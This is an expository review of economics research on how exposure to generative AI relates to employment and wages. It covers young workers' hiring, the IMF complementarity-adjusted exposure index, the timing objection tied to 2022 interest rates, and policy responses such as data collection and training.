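Employment has changed differently for young and experienced workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Their main exposure measure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, and they also use data on what people do with Claude.

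Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them.

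Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern with five other exposure measures, including the AIOE and both generative scores. In each case, employment of young workers fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed.

It is less clear that AI is the cause, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points. This could mean that something else has hurt graduates' prospects, or that AI affects graduates most because it supplies the knowledge they learned in college. In the American Community Survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 percentage points and indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

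### Whether the pay and employment findings conflict

Falling employment among the young and a rising return to early experience could have the same cause, even though they seem at odds. If employers want fewer beginners, they may hire fewer of them and pay them less relative to experienced colleagues, which would make pay rise more steeply early in a career.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that selection may also affect their early-career estimate. If the young workers who remain in exposed occupations are unusually able, the estimate may partly reflect who has a job rather than what employers pay for experience. The direction of this bias depends on which workers are missing. If firms have become choosier about new graduates, the newest workers are stronger than before and their average pay is higher. That narrows the pay gap between them and colleagues with a few more years of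 experience, so this kind of selection would hide a rising return to experience rather than create the appearance of one.

Slower hiring could also have the opposite effect. With fewer firms recruiting, workers with three years of experience would be more likely to have spent all three in the same job. If staying with an employer raises pay, the pay gap between them and new graduates would widen. The measured return to experience would then rise even if employers valued experience no more than before.

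The payroll data show little sign of strong selection among new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure and young workers' starting pay, which should have risen in exposed jobs if firms were hiring only the best candidates. But their data cover only base pay, so higher bonuses or share awards would not appear.

The choice of exposure measure may matter more than selection. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use Eloundou and colleagues' measure. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues used it, the early-career rise in the return to experience was only 0.06 log points and not significant, which leaves little change in early-career pay for selection to explain.

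## Whether exposure leads to augmentation or substitution

Telemarketers have the highest language modelling score, and that score would be the same whether AI helped them or replaced them. Felten and colleagues describe both possibilities. Software could feed the customer's replies into a language model during the call and give the telemarketer prompts to read out, or a bot could make the call. In their 2024 paper *Generative AI Requires Broad Labor Policy Considerations*, they still called it an "unanswered question" whether and when generative AI automates or augments work. Seamans predicted that year that AI would create some jobs and destroy others but mostly change jobs, as computers and the internet did.

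### Why augmentation can still cost jobs

Even if we knew that AI would only ever help telemarketers, we couldn't say how many would keep their jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 telemarketers who each make 100 calls a day, and AI augments their work so that each can make 200. The firm needs only 50 workers if clients still want 10,000 calls a day, but it needs 150 if calls become so cheap that clients want 30,000.

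Employment holds steady only if demand doubles too. If the firm passes the whole saving on to clients, halving the price of a call, it needs 100 × 2^(ε − 1) workers. Here ε is the elasticity of demand, or how strongly demand responds to price, which no exposure score includes. The firm needs 50 workers if the elasticity is 0, 100 if it is 1, and 150 if it is about 1.6.

The job loss may also fall on someone other than the exposed worker. In *AI and Jobs*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one high-skilled worker and two low-skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks, and the firm fills the freed time with work the other two used to do. It then needs fewer low-skilled workers, while the exposed worker's job is safe. A researcher who compared exposed workers with unexposed ones would conclude that exposure protects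 jobs.

### The IMF's complementarity adjustment

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made the main attempt to add the missing judgment to the AIOE. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, a working paper from October of that year, reduce an occupation's score according to how likely AI is to support its workers:

C-AIOEᵢ = AIOEᵢ × (1 − (θᵢ − θₘᵢₙ))

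Here θᵢ is the potential for AI to complement workers in occupation i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and θₘᵢₙ is the lowest value for any occupation. A high adjusted score means high exposure with little complementarity, which the researchers interpret as a greater risk of replacement. The formula works only with non-negative scores, because multiplying a negative score, such as −1 on the standardised scale, by a fraction would raise it.

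The inputs for θ come from O*NET. Pizzinelli and colleagues chose 11 of its 57 "work contexts", which describe the physical and social setting of a job, and added its job zones, which rank occupations by the preparation they require.

| Component of θ | Inputs | Why a high value should favour augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face contact, public speaking | People will still want humans to explain and persuade |
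| Responsibility | Responsibility for outcomes and for others' health | Someone has to be accountable |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, closeness to other people | Replacing the worker would also take costly machinery |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom and frequency of decisions | Society won't leave grave decisions to unsupervised software |
| Routine | Low automation so far, unstructured work | Work without set procedures is hard to codify |
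| Skills | Job zone | Long training leaves room to teach the use of AI |

Each work context has a value from 0 to 100, and the researchers multiply the job zone, which ranges from 1 to 5, by 20 to put it on a similar scale. They average the inputs within each component, then average the six components and divide by 100. The results range from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, so the adjustment can lower a score by at most 47 percent.

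Lawyers and telemarketers have similar AIOE scores, but telemarketers have much lower complementarity (θ). Suppose, for illustration, that both occupations have an AIOE of 0.80, and that θ is 0.71 for lawyers and 0.41 for telemarketers. The lawyers' adjusted score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.48, and the telemarketers' is 0.80 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.72. In the actual data, managers are about as exposed as clerical workers, but clerical workers have the highest adjusted scores of any broad group.

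The adjustment also changes the implications for inequality. About 30 percent of US workers are in occupations with above-median exposure and below-median complementarity, and Pizzinelli and colleagues find that these workers are spread fairly evenly across earnings levels. Workers with high exposure and high complementarity are mostly near the top of the earnings distribution. If θ measures complementarity accurately, the risks of AI are spread across earnings levels, while the gains go mainly to people who already earn well.

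But θ is largely a forecast of what societies will allow. The researchers acknowledge that people may come to trust AI to diagnose patients or fly planes, and they offer a version of the formula that multiplies (θᵢ − θₘᵢₙ) by a weight w between 0 and 1. Setting w to 0.5 halves the gap between the lawyers and telemarketers above, from 0.24 to 0.12. No data determine the right value of w. They also checked that no single component dominates θ, which supports how they built it but doesn't show that workers with a high θ fare better.

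The job zones are the most debatable input, because using them assumes that long training helps people work with AI. *Follow the money* offers some support for this assumption, finding that among occupations with similar AIOE scores, AI startups are less likely to target those that require more education and training. This suggests less pressure to replace these workers, but it doesn't prove that AI will help them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the return to schooling fell in exposed occupations, which is evidence against this assumption.

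### Evidence from how people use AI

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns instead looked at what workers ask AI to do, measuring an occupation's exposure by the share of conversations with Claude that concern its tasks. They used Anthropic's labels, which class a conversation as automating if the user delegates a task with little further involvement, and as augmenting if the user learns something, checks work or refines it with Claude. Across occupations in 2024, a 1 percent increase in automating exposure was associated with 2.3 percent lower hourly wages, and a 1 percent increase in augmenting exposure with 2.5 percent higher wages. A 1 percent increase in total exposure was associated with 0.5 percent higher wages.

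The signs of these estimates are more believable than their sizes. Taken literally, the estimate for automation means that an occupation with twice the automating exposure and the same augmenting exposure would pay about 80 percent less. The two kinds of exposure also tend to rise together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The wages come from a single year, so the result may only show that well-paid work suits collaboration with AI. Software developers and professors, for example, use Claude mostly in augmenting ways, but they were well paid before it existed.

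Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same labels to study changes in employment between November 2022 and June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automating use, while augmenting use had no significant association with growth. Among those aged 41 to 49, augmenting use was associated with growth about 2 points higher. Later data from Claude gave a similar result for young workers.

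This is better evidence that the type of use matters, because it follows occupations over time. But the labels describe conversations rather than jobs, so delegating a task doesn't necessarily mean that AI is replacing the worker. For example, an analyst who delegates a whole report to Claude may write more reports as a result.

### Evidence on unemployment and pay

In August 2025, Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked for job losses from AI and found very little evidence of them. They measured exposure mainly with the AIOE. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Highly exposed workers weren't leaving the labour force or switching to less exposed occupations more often than before.

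They repeated the analysis with four other measures and got broadly similar results. On two of them, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else. The difference was about 0.2 points with the version of Eloundou and colleagues' measure that GPT-4 produced, and about 0.3 points with a measure by Eisfeldt and colleagues, which also relied on a language model's judgments.

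The AIOE doesn't distinguish augmentation from substitution, so gains in some exposed occupations could mask losses in others in Eckhardt and Goldschlag's averages. Unemployment is also a poor measure of hiring. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one belongs to no exposure group. This may help explain why the payroll data show a large shortfall among young workers even when Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the AIOE. On their main measure, that shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and has grown since.

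Pay may have responded more broadly than employment. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) used Eloundou and colleagues' exposure measure and government wage data for knowledge-intensive industries such as finance, information and professional services. They compared occupations within the same industry and year, adjusting for how easily people can do the work from home. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with a 6.7 percent fall in median hourly wages in 2024 and a 4.9 percent fall in 2025, both relative to 2022. They detected no change in employment.

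The size of the fall depends heavily on the weighting. Azar and colleagues give more weight to some occupations so that the more and less exposed ones are otherwise comparable. Without this weighting, the average fall since 2022 is roughly 1 percent instead of 4.6 percent, though it is still statistically significant.

Online career profiles and job advertisements suggest a possible reason for the fall. Over the same range of exposure, Azar and colleagues found that the share of workers moving directly to another job each year dropped by 2.8 percentage points, or 29 percent of its earlier level. Moves into long spells without work didn't change. Workers' decisions to leave also became less sensitive to pay, so employers can pay less without losing as many people.

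However, lower pay doesn't prove substitution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an argument by David Autor and Neil Thompson that wages can fall when technology takes over the expert part of a job. A telemarketer with excellent prompts might sell more but earn less, because a beginner with the same prompts could do nearly as well. The evidence on pay also conflicts. Azar and colleagues estimate that starting wages were 10.8 percent lower by 2026 over the same range of exposure, whereas the payroll data showed no such pattern for young workers. Azar and colleagues' starting wages are partly modelled from other sources, though advertised wages fell too.

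### The timing objection

In a 2026 review of the research, the think tank Brookings judged the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive, partly because job postings in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT was released. That finding comes from *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet. They sorted more than 238 million US job postings using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure measure and found that postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before the release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March.

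They also doubt that companies could have reacted so fast. Almost half the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI did not release the business version of ChatGPT until that August.

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that a general hiring slowdown could look like a decline specific to entry-level jobs. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody and lays off nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. They found that postings for junior and senior roles fell roughly in parallel, as would be expected under this explanation.

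Unemployment claims show a similar pattern. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations started rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which accepted part of the objection. When they controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline for young workers in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024, so other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. But they rejected interest rates as the main cause, because exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to them. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI. Their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and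 mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work.

Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the later data. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' August 2026 figures, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, and had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. A decline caused only by the end of a boom should have stopped there, but relative employment fell by roughly another 17 points, and it kept falling after interest rates stabilised and then came down. Azar and colleagues also compare within industries, which removes any shock that hits a whole industry equally, and the wage effect they find becomes significant only in 2024.

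The objection is therefore right that AI shouldn't be blamed for the slump of 2022 and early 2023, but it doesn't explain the later decline. AI is a plausible cause of that decline, though lasting changes such as remote work and disrupted schooling during the pandemic could have contributed.

### What to do before the answer is known

In their 2024 article, Felten and colleagues drew two policy conclusions from this uncertainty. The first was that statistical agencies should measure how firms use generative AI and how it affects workers, for instance by adding questions to the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey. The second was that labour policy should be broad and flexible and should not target particular occupations or groups, "at least initially". They favoured public support for training in digital skills, including apprenticeships outside the building trades, and the removal of barriers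 to changing jobs, such as non-compete agreements and unnecessary occupational licensing.

Uncertainty is a good reason not to use exposure scores to choose who gets help. In the example of the 100 telemarketers, a programme to move them into other work would be useful if the firm needed only 50, but would take workers away from a growing occupation if it needed 150. Making it easier to change jobs helps in both cases, since workers can leave a shrinking occupation or enter a growing one.

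The case for broad training is weaker. Digital skills are most useful to people whose jobs survive in a new form, so this policy helps more if AI augments workers than if it replaces them. A government that didn't know which to expect could instead insure workers in every occupation against losing their job or part of their pay. Felten and colleagues have a better argument for public training, which is that firms underinvest in training because the workers they train may leave for a competitor. This would be true even if everyone knew what AI was going to do.

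Azar and colleagues' later finding that exposed workers change employers less often strengthens the case for mobility. But if they move less because openings are scarce, banning non-compete agreements will help only a little. *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility* (Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2024) found that college-educated workers in Brazil and the UK often move from exposed jobs with low complementarity to exposed jobs with high complementarity. Workers without degrees may need more help to make that move.

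The evidence also weakens the advice not to target groups. If the main problem is that firms hire fewer young people, retraining people who already have jobs would miss many of those affected. Tax credits for firms that take on apprentices, such as the South Carolina example that Felten and colleagues mention, would fit the problem better. They would make sense even if interest rates or the pandemic caused part of the drop in hiring, although they should be temporary if the drop is.

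The proposal to collect better data has held up best. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and Massenkoff and McCrory all depend on one company's records to separate automating from augmenting uses. Surveys of firms can provide an independent check, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag report early results. About 27 percent of firms using AI said it had replaced tasks workers used to do, but roughly 95 percent of firms reported no net effect on employment. A useful survey would also have to ask about pay and entry-level hiring, where later studies found changes that questions about headcount alone would miss.
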